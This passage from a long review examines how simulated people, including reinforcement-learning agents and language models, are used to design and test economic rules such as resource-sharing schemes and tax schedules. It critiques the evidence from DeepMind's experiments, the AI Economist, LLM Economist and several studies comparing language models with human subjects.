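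All the people in these experiments were simulated, and Zhang and colleagues gave them traits that never change. The experiments therefore can't test the assumption that traits stay fixed, which is the one most likely to fail with real people and seems to have failed with the workers in the Zurich minimum-wage experiment.

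## An AI that allocates a shared resource

The DeepMind team behind Democratic AI later studied a game in which players can permanently use up a shared resource. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, and published the final version, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, in *Nature Communications* in March 2025. This time the AI's goal was to maximise the players' total earnings rather than their votes. It also had a memory, so a player's share could depend on earlier rounds.

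These experiments come closer than Democratic AI to showing whether virtual players can predict behaviour under an unfamiliar rule, because one of the rules was absent from the games used to train the virtual players.

### How the pool grows and shrinks

Four players share a pool of 200 coins. Each round, a rule divides the pool among them, and each player decides how much of their share to return and keeps the rest as earnings. Returned coins grow by 40 per cent and go back into the pool, which holds at most 200. In the first three experiments a game lasted 40 rounds, though the players didn't know this, and a pool that fell to zero could not recover.

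In a round that Koster and colleagues use as an illustration, four players receive 50 coins each and return 14, 0, 0 and 28. Together they keep 158 coins. The 42 they return grow to 58.8, which is all that is left for the next round. If they had returned five-sevenths of the 200 coins, about 143, the pool would have been full again. They could then have kept 57 coins together every round, for a total of more than 158 by the third round.

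The standard rules are mixtures of equal and proportional sharing:

share = w × pool/4 + (1 − w) × pool × (player's returned coins / all returned coins)

With w = 1 everyone gets the same, and with w = 0 players get back in proportion to what they returned. After the round above, the 58.8 coins would go out like this:

| Rule | Returned 14 | Returned 0 (each of two) | Returned 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
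| Equal (w = 1) | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Mixed (w = 0.5) | 17.2 | 7.4 | 27.0 |
| Proportional (w = 0) | 19.6 | 0 | 39.2 |

Under proportional sharing, the two players who returned nothing receive nothing, so they have nothing to return in the next round and are out for the rest of the game.

### The first AI rule

The first virtual players learned from 537 games. In 303 of these, the rule was either random or a mixture, with w drawn afresh for each game, and some of these rules held back part of the pool. In the other 234, people played under early prototypes of the AI rule. The article's main text mentions only the mixtures, which makes the later predictions seem to extrapolate further from the training games than they did.

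The team chose four versions of the trained network because their simulated groups earned a lot under the standard rules and little under the random one. This is an odd way to choose a model of human behaviour, since it doesn't measure how well the model predicts what people do. The AI then trained only on these virtual players.

In the first experiment, 160 new groups played, 40 under each of four rules.

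| Rule | Games with coins left after round 40 | Games with all four players still receiving coins |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| AI | 65% | about 35% |

The AI rule kept the pool going about as long as the proportional rule, but with more people in the game. Koster and colleagues reported total earnings about 150 per cent higher than under the proportional rule, which was the best of the other three. Earnings were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient (zero means perfect equality) of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4.

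Simulations with virtual players had predicted this pattern. Simulated and human games overlapped closely in total earnings, inequality, how many players stayed active and when the pool ran out. The comparison relies on plots of human games laid over simulated ones, without an error score like the one Pathak and Shi calculated for Boston, so it is hard to say how large the differences were.

People had also played under this rule before the experiment. The team had run exploratory games, about 97, judging by the sizes of the datasets, and discovered in them how well the rule worked. Its success with people in the experiment is therefore less surprising. The earlier games matter less for the virtual players, because the team did not retrain them on those games before the experiment.

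### A simpler version that people could follow

To find out what the AI had learned, the researchers fed it false information about the size of the pool. When they told it the pool was a tenth of its real size, it shared out coins much as the proportional rule would. When they exaggerated the size, it shared them more equally. It also cut off players who returned too little, usually for one to five rounds, and then tried to bring them back with a generous offer.

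The team turned the first of these habits into a formula in which w depends on the pool:

w = (pool/200)^k

The researchers tried about a hundred values of the exponent k on the virtual players and kept k = 22, which produced the highest earnings. With an exponent this large, the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full.

| Pool | w | Coins offered to a player who returned nothing |
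|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| 170 | 0.03 | 1.2 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 200 | 1 | 50 |

Players can return only whole coins, so someone who has dropped out can't rejoin until the pool reaches about 170. In the simulations, letting people back in earlier worked badly because their offers were too small to be useful.

The simplified rule is a proper held-out rule, and it came from a search on the human model. Simulations with the virtual players suggested that it would do very well and probably match the AI rule. The results of the second experiment, which had about 40 groups per rule, matched this prediction. Both rules produced higher earnings than the proportional rule, with no detectable difference between them, and the simplified rule had the lowest inequality of the three.

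It was a fairly easy test, though. In any single round, the simplified rule allocates exactly what some mixture in the training games would have allocated, and only the way w changes during a game is new. Unlike the savings club's model, these virtual players were mostly interpolating between rules that people had already played under.

Unlike earlier players, the players in this experiment also read a description of their rule. The virtual players, which do not take such a description as input, still predicted the real players' behaviour well. This suggests that the description had little effect on behaviour, but no group played the simplified rule without reading it.

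### Retraining on the new games

The team now had data from 453 more groups, including some that had played under the first AI rule and the simplified one. They trained larger virtual players on all 990 games and used them to design a second AI rule. In the third experiment, 80 groups played under this rule and 80 under the simplified one. Groups earned more under the second AI rule, a difference that would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, but outcomes were again clearly more equal under the simplified rule. Simulations with the new virtual players had roughly predicted both results.

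The new data may not be the reason for the different result, because no experiment compared the two AI rules directly and the team had enlarged the networks as well as the dataset. The first AI rule also tied with the simplified rule in a test with half as many groups, so a small advantage could have gone unnoticed. The team retrained only once, so it is unclear whether more rounds would have settled on a stable rule.

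Players rated the simplified rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging people to contribute than the AI rule, and they were keener to play under it again, even though it earned them less. The instructions probably explain some of this difference. People under the simplified rule read how it worked, while people under the AI rule read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Each group also rated only the rule it had played under, so nobody chose between the two.

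Still, players had some reason to complain about the AI's rule. Unlike the simplified rule, it sometimes cut off people who had just returned a sizeable amount. The designer could not have learned from the virtual players that this would annoy anyone, because they predict only how many coins people return, not what people think of the rule. Democratic AI had a separate formula for votes, but the AI here had no equivalent. In simulations, the team could make the AI's rule more equal by adding a penalty for inequality to its goal. This lowered earnings, and the team did not test the resulting rule on people.

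### Three games in a row

People who have played once may play differently the next time. In the fourth experiment, 80 groups each played three games, each starting with a pool of 200. A game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after every further round. Half the groups played under the second AI rule and half under the proportional rule.

The AI rule produced higher earnings in all three games. The gap widened between the first game and the third, as earnings rose under the AI rule and fell under the proportional rule. Both changes are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005 and p = 0.016, respectively).

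The fall is less surprising than the other half of this result, because earlier research cited in *How experience affects sustainable behavior when sharing a common pool resource* found that people tend to play repeated resource games less sustainably over time. The effects of interventions can also fade. *From self-interest to collective action* (Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues, 2025) tested giving players a default amount to take from a common pool. A low default reduced what people took at first, but they soon took as much as a control group with no default. The AI rule's advantage, by contrast, grew over three games, which is evidence that it didn't work only on beginners.

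The comparison is flawed because the team gave the proportional groups extra instructions. These stated that the pool would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29 per cent of each offer, but that one player who kept more might earn more than the others. The team may have meant this to help the proportional groups, but it also showed them how to exploit one another.

Koster and colleagues report no forecast from the virtual players for this experiment, so its results are evidence about the AI rule but not about the human model. The virtual players had learned from single games, which don't show how a group plays its second or third. In the notation of performative prediction, the rule, θ, stayed the same from one game to the next, while the distribution of behaviour under it, D(θ), changed in a direction that happened to favour the designer.

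### Why the predictions may have held

The variety of the training games is probably the main reason. They covered the whole range from equal to proportional sharing, along with random allocations and prototypes of the AI rule. The transformers that forecast simulated economies also did much better under a new policy rule after training on a range of rules. The prototype games may have mattered most for the first AI rule. A purely proportional rule never lets anyone back in, so games played under it contain no examples of what people do when they return. The data are public, so someone could check this by retraining the virtual players without the 234 prototype games.

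It also helped that people make the same decision under every rule, which is how much of an offer to return. A new rule changes the size and order of the offers but doesn't create a new kind of action, whereas the San Francisco railway did create one for commuters. Players could not talk to each other, bring in friends or hide what they had returned. People can respond to a tax rule in many more ways.

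Finally, the whole session took between 15 and 35 minutes. That gave players little time to work out how to exploit a rule they could observe only through its offers, and it was probably too short for a norm to form and then break down. By comparison, the Haifa parents took weeks to settle into arriving late.

### Games of 271 rounds

To predict what would happen well beyond 40 rounds, Koster and colleagues simulated 512 games of up to 1,000 rounds under each of three rules. The pool lasted an average of 271 rounds under the first AI rule, 105 under the proportional rule and 32 under equal sharing. Games under the first AI rule varied widely, with a standard deviation of 251 rounds.

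The average of 271 rounds comes from simulations, and nobody tested it on people. In the first experiment, 35 per cent of the human games under the AI rule had collapsed by round 40. If those lasted 20 rounds on average, the rest would have to last about 400 for the overall average to reach 271. The data used to train the virtual players included no human play beyond round 40, so it couldn't show whether people would grow bored or try something new at round 200. The team acknowledges that simulations with a larger pool or faster growth have the same weakness, because everyone in the training data had played with the same pool size and growth rate.

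A later study shows how a rule that looks good over a short run can fail over a long one. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extended the idea to networks of 50 simulated individuals, each at the centre of a local pool shared with its neighbours. Each individual either cooperates or doesn't, and copies a random neighbour with a probability that depends on how much more that neighbour earned. With the study's settings, an individual copies about 88 per cent of the time when the neighbour earned 2 units more.

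Over 200 steps, the length of its training games, the AI raised cooperation to nearly 100 per cent on networks with a few highly connected members. The researchers then ran it for 20,000 steps on networks it had not been trained on. On two of the four types of network, cooperation rose at first but later declined, and inequality increased sharply. The researchers derived a simplified rule from the AI's behaviour that took account of how many neighbours each individual had, and this rule kept working on all four types.

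The simulated individuals followed the same formula throughout, so the model of their behaviour was exact, but the AI's rule still failed outside its training conditions. Real people would also change their behaviour. The only human contribution was indirect, through the simplified rule that Koster and colleagues had tested on people. Training succeeded in seven of eight runs when the AI could begin by imitating a version of that rule, and in none of eight when its only examples were equal and proportional sharing.

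### Clones that lose human conventions

A human model can match totals closely and still handle unusual situations wrongly. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, October 2026) examined this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. A player can give a hint by telling a partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. Experienced players read more into these hints than their literal content. In one convention, a hint about one card means the partner should play a different card that nobody has mentioned.

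Fukushima and Puphal calculated how often each play should fail if hints meant only what they literally say, then subtracted how often it actually failed. The difference measures how much players gain by inferring more than a hint states. When people played an unhinted card straight after a colour hint about another card, the expected failure rate was 69.6 per cent and the actual rate was 5.7 per cent, a difference of 63.9 points.

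They then trained a network to imitate people, using 1,700 games. The table compares this clone with people, in percentage points.

| Play | People | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| Newest card, right after a colour hint about it | about 51 | 59.9 |
| After a colour hint about a different card | 61.3 | −5.7 |
| After a number hint about a different card | 41.1 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, with no hint about it | 48.8 | −32.0 |

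The clone learned the common convention but not the rarer ones. It played unhinted cards, as people do, but at the wrong moments, and when it played its newest card unhinted, it failed 95.5 per cent of the time. A clone of an AI player, trained in the same way on a similar number of games, kept most of its original's habits, so imitation itself was not the problem. The clone of human players lost the habits that were rare in its training data, where plays of unhinted cards made up only about 2 per cent.

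The clone's partner may account for part of the loss. Two copies of the human clone scored zero in every game together, so Fukushima and Puphal paired it with an AI player that seldom uses the indirect conventions. A person with that partner might also read a hidden message into a hint that had none. The clone of the AI player did better with the same partner when playing unhinted cards, so the partner doesn't explain all of the loss. A test with human partners would be more convincing.

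The rules of Hanabi never changed, so these conventions were missing even under the rules used for training. The danger is greater for a rule designer, because a new rule can make a rare situation common. The resource game left little room for such conventions, since players could communicate only through the coins they returned, and its main measures were totals over a whole game. If a new rule depended on players taking turns or signalling to each other, virtual players might match people's average contributions under the old rules and still fail to reproduce the behaviour that mattered under the new one.

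More training data may help, since the clones of the AI player became steadily more faithful as their training set grew from 1,858 games to 20,000. An established Hanabi benchmark uses stand-ins for human players that were trained on 147,621 games, but Fukushima and Puphal did not test whether these stand-ins keep the rarer conventions.

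## Tax schedules designed on simulated taxpayers who adapt

A designer can give simulated people goals and let them work out how to behave under each candidate rule, whereas virtual players can only imitate what people have already done. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) tries this with income tax. A neural network called the planner sets the tax rates, and simulated workers learn by trial and error how to get the most money for the least effort.

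The approach resembles economists' models with deep parameters, but the simulated workers learn to make decisions through practice, so the researchers can study an economy too complicated to solve with equations.

### The building game

Four simulated workers move around a grid collecting wood and stone. A worker can turn one unit of each into a house, which pays between 11.3 and 22.2 coins depending on the worker's skill, or sell the materials to another worker. Each game lasts 1,000 steps and contains ten tax years. At the end of each year, workers pay tax on that year's income under seven brackets copied from the American system, and the revenue goes back to them in equal shares.

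Moving, gathering, trading and building all take effort. A worker who has C coins and has done L units of labour has a utility of

(C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L

The number η controls how quickly extra coins lose their value. If η is 0.5, for example, 21 more coins add 2 units of utility for a worker who has 100 coins, but only about 1 for a worker who has 400. Nothing else affects utility, including whether a tax is fair or what a worker's neighbours earn.

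The simulated workers specialise without being told how to make a living. The least skilled gather materials and sell them, while the most skilled buy materials and build.

The planner's goal is to maximise the total number of coins multiplied by an equality score, which is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything. Suppose the workers would have 10, 20, 30 and 140 coins without taxes. The total is 200 and the equality score is 0.33, so the product is 67. If a tax leaves them with 30, 35, 40 and 75 coins, the total falls to 180, but the equality score rises to 0.74 and the product to 133.

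### Random taxes first

Training the planner and the workers together is difficult because each keeps changing the other's task. Workers who have barely learned to build may respond to a high tax by giving up work altogether. The planner would then learn from behaviour that better-trained workers would not show.

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), the version of the system published in *Science Advances*, trains simulated workers and a tax planner in stages. The workers first practise for 50 million steps without taxes. They then train for another billion steps with taxes that are highly random at first and limited by a gradually rising ceiling. The planner begins to search for a good tax schedule only after the workers have experienced a wide range of them. When it started too early, it failed to improve.

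Unlike the virtual players in Democratic AI, the workers' network receives the current rule, here the tax rates, as an input. When the planner tries a new schedule, the workers can therefore respond at once, using what they have learned about similar schedules, and then keep learning.

### Better than the formula, in simulation

The main rival was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the tax rate on the next coin a person earns as

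(1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the value the government places on extra money for people above that income, relative to extra money for the average person. The number a describes how incomes are distributed around that income. The elasticity, e, is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep rises by 1 per cent.

In the 2020 version, the planner's taxes scored 16 per cent higher than the Saez formula's on equality times productivity. In the 2022 version, the gain was 12 per cent with four workers and 8.6 per cent with ten. The researchers also trained the planner to maximise the workers' utility, giving more weight to poorer workers, and it beat the formula by 8 and 2 per cent respectively. In a much simpler economy that satisfied the formula's assumptions, the planner reached nearly the same rates as the formula, which is good evidence that the search works.

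The tax rate that Saez's formula gives depends heavily on the elasticity. When Zheng and colleagues estimated the elasticity from simulated workers under flat taxes, they got about 0.87, but the formula performed best with a value of about 3. If G is 0.4 and a is 2, the first value gives a tax rate of 26 per cent and the second gives 9 per cent. They attribute much of the mismatch to workers' effects on one another, which the formula leaves out because it assumes that people respond independently. For example, if the best builder's tax rate rises, that worker buys fewer materials, so prices fall and the gatherers earn less, although their own tax rate has not changed. The 2022 comparison used the elasticity at which the formula performed best, so the planner's advantage doesn't come from a poor estimate.

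The workers also learned to avoid tax. If the rate is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 20 per cent on anything above that, a worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax. One who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays only 70. Workers shifted income between years like this under both the planner's taxes and Saez's, which have lower rates on some higher bands of income. They didn't do it under American federal rates, which rise with income. A network trained to imitate taxpayers under the federal rates would therefore have had no examples of this behaviour to copy.

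Zheng and colleagues scored each tax schedule on simulated workers who had trained under it. The gains show that the planner solved the simulated problem, but they are not evidence about real taxpayers.

### The claim to escape Lucas's critique

Zheng and colleagues write that the system "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the workers adapt along with the policy. This is partly right, but how the workers adapt still depends on what the designers assumed about the workers' goals, the actions open to them and how they learn.

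An invented example shows how much the assumed goals matter. Suppose a worker who earns z coins and pays tax at rate t has a utility of

(1 − t)z − z^(1 + 1/e)/(1 + 1/e)

The worker's best choice is then z = (1 − t)^e. The designer builds simulated workers with e = 1, but real workers have e = 3.

| Tax rate | Income, simulated | Revenue, simulated | Income, real | Revenue, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
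| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

A designer who wants as much revenue as possible will choose a rate of 50 per cent, because that rate raises the most from the simulated workers. With real workers it raises a quarter of the predicted revenue, and a rate of 25 per cent would have raised more. The prediction is wrong even though the simulated workers re-optimised perfectly at every rate. If the training records were collected under no tax, they could not have revealed the mistake, because both kinds of worker earn exactly 1 coin when untaxed.

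Zheng and colleagues calibrated their simulation by adjusting the workers' skills, disutility of labour and η until incomes under federal tax rates roughly matched American incomes in 2018. Other combinations might match those incomes equally well but imply a different response to a new tax.

The assumed goals also exclude any change in norms. A tax can't make these workers resentful or make them think everyone else is cheating. In the formula from Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, this amounts to setting λc and λm to zero.

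The simulated workers can move income from one year to another but can't hide it, because the program reports all of it to the planner. They also can't move abroad or learn a new trade. Adaptive agents can find loopholes that surprise their designers, as the tax avoidance shows, but only by combining actions the designers included.

The simulated workers also learn differently from real taxpayers. They all share one network, so what one discovers becomes available to the rest, and they have a billion steps to learn. Zheng and colleagues defend the assumption of rational behaviour by arguing that taxes involve high stakes and recur. That argument is reasonable for where behaviour will eventually settle, but weaker for the first few years of a new tax.

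The simulated workers may not find their best response to a tax schedule. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that reinforcement learning algorithms can settle on inferior behaviour without any sign of it. A planner could then rely on a weakness in the simulated workers that real people don't share, as may have happened when the Democratic AI team trained a designer on self-interested players.

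Rawat also notes that economists mostly have to rely on historical data, while researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) usually have "simulator omnipotence", meaning that they control the process that generates their data and can run it as often as they like. This control makes the AI Economist's search possible, but running the simulation for longer would not correct a wrong assumption about taxpayers. Tacchetti and colleagues, including David Parkes, one of the AI Economist's designers, likewise accept that the validity of such results depends on how plausible the model is and how well it fits the data.

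### A test with paid players

In the 2020 version, Zheng and colleagues also report an experiment with people. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and put them in groups of four. They planned for each person to play four games in random order, one with no taxes, one with federal rates, one with Saez's rates and one with an AI schedule. Players received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their utility in the game.

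People needed a simpler and slower game than the simulated workers did.

| | Simulated workers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | Allowed | Removed |
| What costs effort | Moving, gathering, trading, building | Building only |
| Labour cost of a house | 10 | 15 |
| Length of a game | 1,000 steps | 3,000 steps in five minutes |
| Income cut-offs for tax brackets | Original | Divided by three |

The researchers removed trading because none of the interfaces they tried was easy enough to use. They lowered the cut-offs because people earned much less than the simulated workers, so the original cut-offs would have left the upper brackets nearly empty. They kept the tax rates unchanged, but correcting the cut-offs still required data from people. Players could also see how many more houses it would be profitable to build that tax year. This made results less erratic but steered people towards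 the optimising behaviour that the design had assumed.

The AI schedule in this test was fixed, and the researchers called it the "Camelback". It taxed incomes between 39 and 160 coins, before the rescaling, more heavily than the other schedules did. They picked it from several AI models that did at least as well as the rival taxes, after finding that planners with more randomness in their choices transferred less well. They don't say whether they learned this from trials with people. If they did, they had chosen the schedule partly on results from people before this test began.

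The first batch had 58 participants and 57 games. The AI schedule did about as well as Saez's on equality times productivity, and its only statistically significant advantage was over having no taxes. The second batch had 57 participants and 68 games, and the researchers kept each group together. For this batch they report a different measure, utility weighted towards players with fewer coins, and the AI schedule did significantly better on it than all three alternatives.

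The AI's Camelback schedule matched Saez's on the goal the planner had trained for and beat it on another. The tie is consistent with the simulation, where the two schedules were also roughly level. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a schedule from the simulation can match Saez's among people. The 16 per cent gain remains untested among people, because it came from a planner that could change the rates every tax year, and no person played under that planner.

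Even the smaller claim needs some caution. Each result comes from only one of the two batches, so neither has been repeated. In the first batch's statistical test, the researchers treated each participant as a separate observation, although all four players in a game shared the same score. This makes chance differences look more convincing than they should. The researchers also dropped the 14 games in which players earned fewer than 1,000 coins between them, mainly to exclude people who had bad connections or didn't move. But a tax that discourages work also lowers earnings, so dropping these games could have removed some of a bad tax's worst results.

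People also blocked each other's way to wood and stone, and sometimes trapped other players in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. Blocking was possible in the simulation too, because nobody can walk through another worker's house. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the lack of trading was partly responsible, since a worker who can buy and sell has less reason to spend time shutting others out. They also suspect that people expect blocking to be a good strategy. Training simulated workers on the game without trading would help separate these explanations.

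Blocking made productivity vary widely from game to game. It also shows that adaptation does not guarantee a correct forecast, because the simulated workers had adapted thoroughly to a game that differed from the one people played.

The article in *Science Advances* omits the human experiment without giving a reason. The experiment had already been dropped from a preprint the year before, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), which states that all its results came from simulation. The published claim about Lucas's critique therefore appears without the team's only evidence from people.

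### Fitting adaptive agents to people

*ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) presents a general framework from the bank JP Morgan that treats the AI Economist as a special case. An outer layer changes some feature of the environment, such as a tax rate, and agents in an inner layer learn behaviour that depends on what they observe of it. Evans and colleagues make a more cautious version of the claim, writing that this "helps mitigate" the Lucas critique.

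The outer layer can also adjust the agents until they resemble people. Evans and colleagues did this for a laboratory market in which producers' price forecasts determine how much they supply, and so the price itself. Prices swing more when people make the forecasts than they would if everyone were perfectly rational. The researchers penalised simulated producers for processing information, and tuned the penalty to match the human data. This reduced the average error in the distribution of prices from 0.013, with perfectly rational agents, to 0.005.

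This partly answers the objection that the agents' limits are invented. But the human data used for tuning and checking came from the same market, and no rule was held out for testing, so the result can't show whether the tuned producers would respond correctly to a rule change. In a separate experiment, Evans and colleagues designed taxes that raised welfare well above its level without taxes, but the households were simulated and not fitted to human behaviour. The obvious next step is to combine the two by tuning agents to people's behaviour under some rules, then forecasting what people do under a different one.

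### Taxpayers made from language models

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the simulated workers' specially trained network with a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the 100 workers has an hourly skill level, drawn from a distribution that matches American census data, and a written persona, such as a 45-year-old teacher who regards tax as a civic duty. Each worker chooses how many hours to work per week, from 0 to 100.

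The planner is also a language model, and its weights stay fixed while it searches. Before each tax year, its prompt lists recent results, the spread of incomes and the best schedule found so far. The model then raises or lowers the rate in each bracket by up to 20 percentage points. The prompt first encourages it to try varied rates and later to settle on those that worked. In one test, the planner reached 85 per cent of the best achievable welfare with both instructions, but only 63 per cent without the instruction to settle.

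Workers needed about 120 steps to adjust to a new schedule. The planner reached 62 per cent of the best welfare when tax years lasted 8 steps and 90 per cent when they lasted 128 steps. With a short tax year, the planner's score is based on behaviour that is still changing, much as the first year of higher inflation gave a misleading result in the Phillips curve example.

The researchers still specify much of these workers' behaviour, even though the workers may seem more human than the AI Economist's. In one version, utility is calculated from income and hours with a formula like the one in the building game. The researchers also include heavy hints in the prompts, such as that cutting hours has lowered a worker's utility, so it should work more. When a worker follows this advice, the program has already done most of the calculation.

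In the other version, the language model also judges whether each worker, given their persona, is satisfied with the tax. Dissatisfaction lowers a worker's utility, and Karten and colleagues set the penalty so that being one bracket away from a suitable tax halves that utility. The planner's schedule raised welfare by 93 per cent compared with federal rates, but this is less impressive given that satisfying dissatisfied workers could nearly double their utility without changing anyone's income or hours.

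Karten and colleagues report in their abstract that the planner improves on Saez's taxes, but in their detailed results a tuned Saez schedule beat the planner in both versions, with and without satisfaction. In the version with satisfaction, it raised welfare by 114 per cent over federal rates. The Saez schedules did have an advantage, because the researchers found them by adjusting the planner's own solution.

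Karten and colleagues then had candidates publish platforms at the end of each tax year and let the workers vote on whether to replace the planner. With three workers, two kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25 per cent less utility. With 100 workers, leadership changed almost every year, and welfare jumped when a good schedule won and drifted when a poor one did.

They argue that voting mitigates the Lucas critique by letting the rules evolve with the economy. But voting changes which rule is in force, while the critique is about whether a model can predict how people will behave under that rule. Frequent changes without a clear pattern could even make prediction harder, as Lucas warned. Regular elections might help a real government correct its mistakes, because the voters would be the people living under the tax. In the simulation, the same language model plays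 both taxpayers and voters, so any error in how it represents people would also affect the elections.

Karten and colleagues report no test with human participants. They matched the simulated workers' skills to census data, but did not compare the workers' hours, satisfaction or votes with those of real people facing a tax change.

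## Language models as stand-ins for people under new rules

The LLM Economist used a language model to play taxpayers without checking it against real ones. Other researchers have made such checks, and some of them expect language models to do well because a model can respond at once to a description of a rule that nobody has lived under. A researcher gives the model a role, some money and some information, describes a situation and records what it chooses. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) call a model used in this way *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory.

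Horton and colleagues argue that language model agents are less exposed to the Lucas critique than the agents in older simulations. In those simulations, a programmer fixed each agent's behaviour, so it stayed the same after the policy changed. A language model is capable of "flexible reasoning about environmental changes", so its behaviour can change with the policy.

The variety of a language model's training data is another reason for optimism. Varied data helped the transformers that forecast simulated economies, and probably the virtual players in the resource game. A language model's training text covers far more rules than either was trained on, along with most published social science.

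But the argument assumes that a language model reasons about a new rule as people would. A model that reasons better than people, or considers different things, can adapt to every rule and still wrongly predict how people will respond, just as the AI Economist's simulated workers could.

### A minimum wage that the employer never hears about

Horton and colleagues simulated one rule change themselves. In an earlier field experiment, Horton had randomly assigned minimum wages to employers in an online labour market. The employers hired nearly as many people as before, but chose more productive ones. For the simulation, the researchers asked 43 language models to hire a dishwasher. One applicant had no experience and wanted $13 an hour, while the other had a year's experience and wanted between $12 and $17. In half the cases, a $15 minimum wage raised any lower request to that amount. The minimum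 wage increased the average experience of the person hired by about one month, or by about three months if the prompt gave $12 as the typical wage. This shift was in the same direction as in the field experiment.

However, the prompt did not mention the minimum wage. It included only the two applicants' requests for pay, which the minimum had brought closer together. An employer who always pays up to $1 an hour extra for a year's experience would pick the experienced applicant at three of the six possible wages without a minimum, and at five with one. A fixed rule of thumb therefore produces the same shift without any reasoning about the new rule.

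In the simulation, the researchers also set the applicants' wage requests and required the employer to hire somebody, so the minimum wage could not lead workers to demand more, as many did in Zurich, or change the number of jobs.

### Recognising a study without reproducing it

A language model's training data may describe the experiment the model is supposed to predict. Horton and colleagues compare two students of game theory, one who has memorised the solution to the prisoner's dilemma but cannot solve the game when the payoffs change, and another who has memorised what an equilibrium is and can find one in a new game. They think language models are often more like the second student. In one of their simulations, agents judged whether a shop could fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm, and the pattern of answers persisted when the researchers translated the question or changed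 the goods on sale.

They also describe a language model that another team trained on taxi rides in New York. It accurately predicted routes between new pairs of junctions, but the street map implied by its predictions left out some streets and included others that don't exist. When the team introduced detours, its predictions became far less accurate. A new rule may similarly reduce the accuracy of a model that predicts well under the old one. Horton and colleagues reply that a model needs less of an inner map if the prompt gives it clear instructions. This is true, but the designer then has to know what instructions people are in effect following.

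*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that memory was not the main problem. The researchers rebuilt 12 classic experiments on judgement, strategic games and social psychology, and gave simulated participants the original instructions. They tested ten models in four versions each: with no identity, with an instruction to act as a participant, with details such as age and occupation, and with those details plus a life story. Then they ran the original statistical tests on the answers.

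They scored two things separately. The first is whether people and simulated participants support the same conclusion. If π_h is the probability that an effect exists given the human data, and π_a is the same probability given the simulated data, the score for one test is

π_h × π_a + (1 − π_h) × (1 − π_a)

If an effect is practically certain based on the human data but has a 13 per cent chance based on the simulated data, the score is 0.13. The second score compares the sizes of the effects. It equals 1 only if the simulation matches both the pattern (which effects are larger than which) and the overall scale.

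The best score for conclusions was 0.53, from Gemini 3 Flash with personal details, and the average was about 0.40. The best score for sizes was 0.265, from Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the original human results are noisy, even a perfect repeat with people would score only about 0.93 on sizes. The pattern of effects across rules was a bigger problem than their overall scale. The correlation between human and simulated effects was never above 0.31, so the simulations gave designers little help in telling strong effects from weak ones, which they need to do when choosing between rules.

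The models could usually recognise the studies but failed to reproduce them. Scores were lowest for the strategic games, although these are very well known. Liu and colleagues suggest that a language model answers as the expected participant would, so its answers lack the variety found in a real group. Adding personal details improved the first score for nine of the ten models, but neither a life story nor a larger model brought a consistent further gain.

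### Effects about twice too large

A much larger study is more encouraging about ranking. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 answer each version of a survey as a representative sample of Americans would, then compared the average answers between versions. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, including in studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended. An earlier working paper from the same project, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85.

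But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. In a commentary on the study, the economist Steve Bickley reports that GPT-4's estimates were around twice as big as the real results. This matters even if GPT-4 ranks the effects correctly. Suppose a bonus costs £100 and the simulation predicts that it will bring in an extra £150. If the true effect is half as large, the bonus brings in £75 and loses money.

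The two studies probably disagree about ranking because they used different kinds of experiment. In most of Ashokkumar's experiments, people read a text and answered questions about it, which is close to what a language model does. *HumanStudy-Bench* includes games in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose, and it compares effects across very different tasks. Rules for sharing money or setting taxes are more like the games.

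Language models can overestimate or underestimate how strongly people react, so halving every forecast would not be a safe correction. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) found that simulated customers reacted more strongly than real ones. But *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites a test on headlines from the website Upworthy in which the raw answers of language models recovered only 39 per cent of the human effect.

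Simulations can also show effects that don't exist. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of language models with 156 published studies. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 per cent of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant among people. A designer who tested many small changes to a rule on such a model could expect a lot of them to look like improvements.

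### Tuned on one game, tested on 1,500 others

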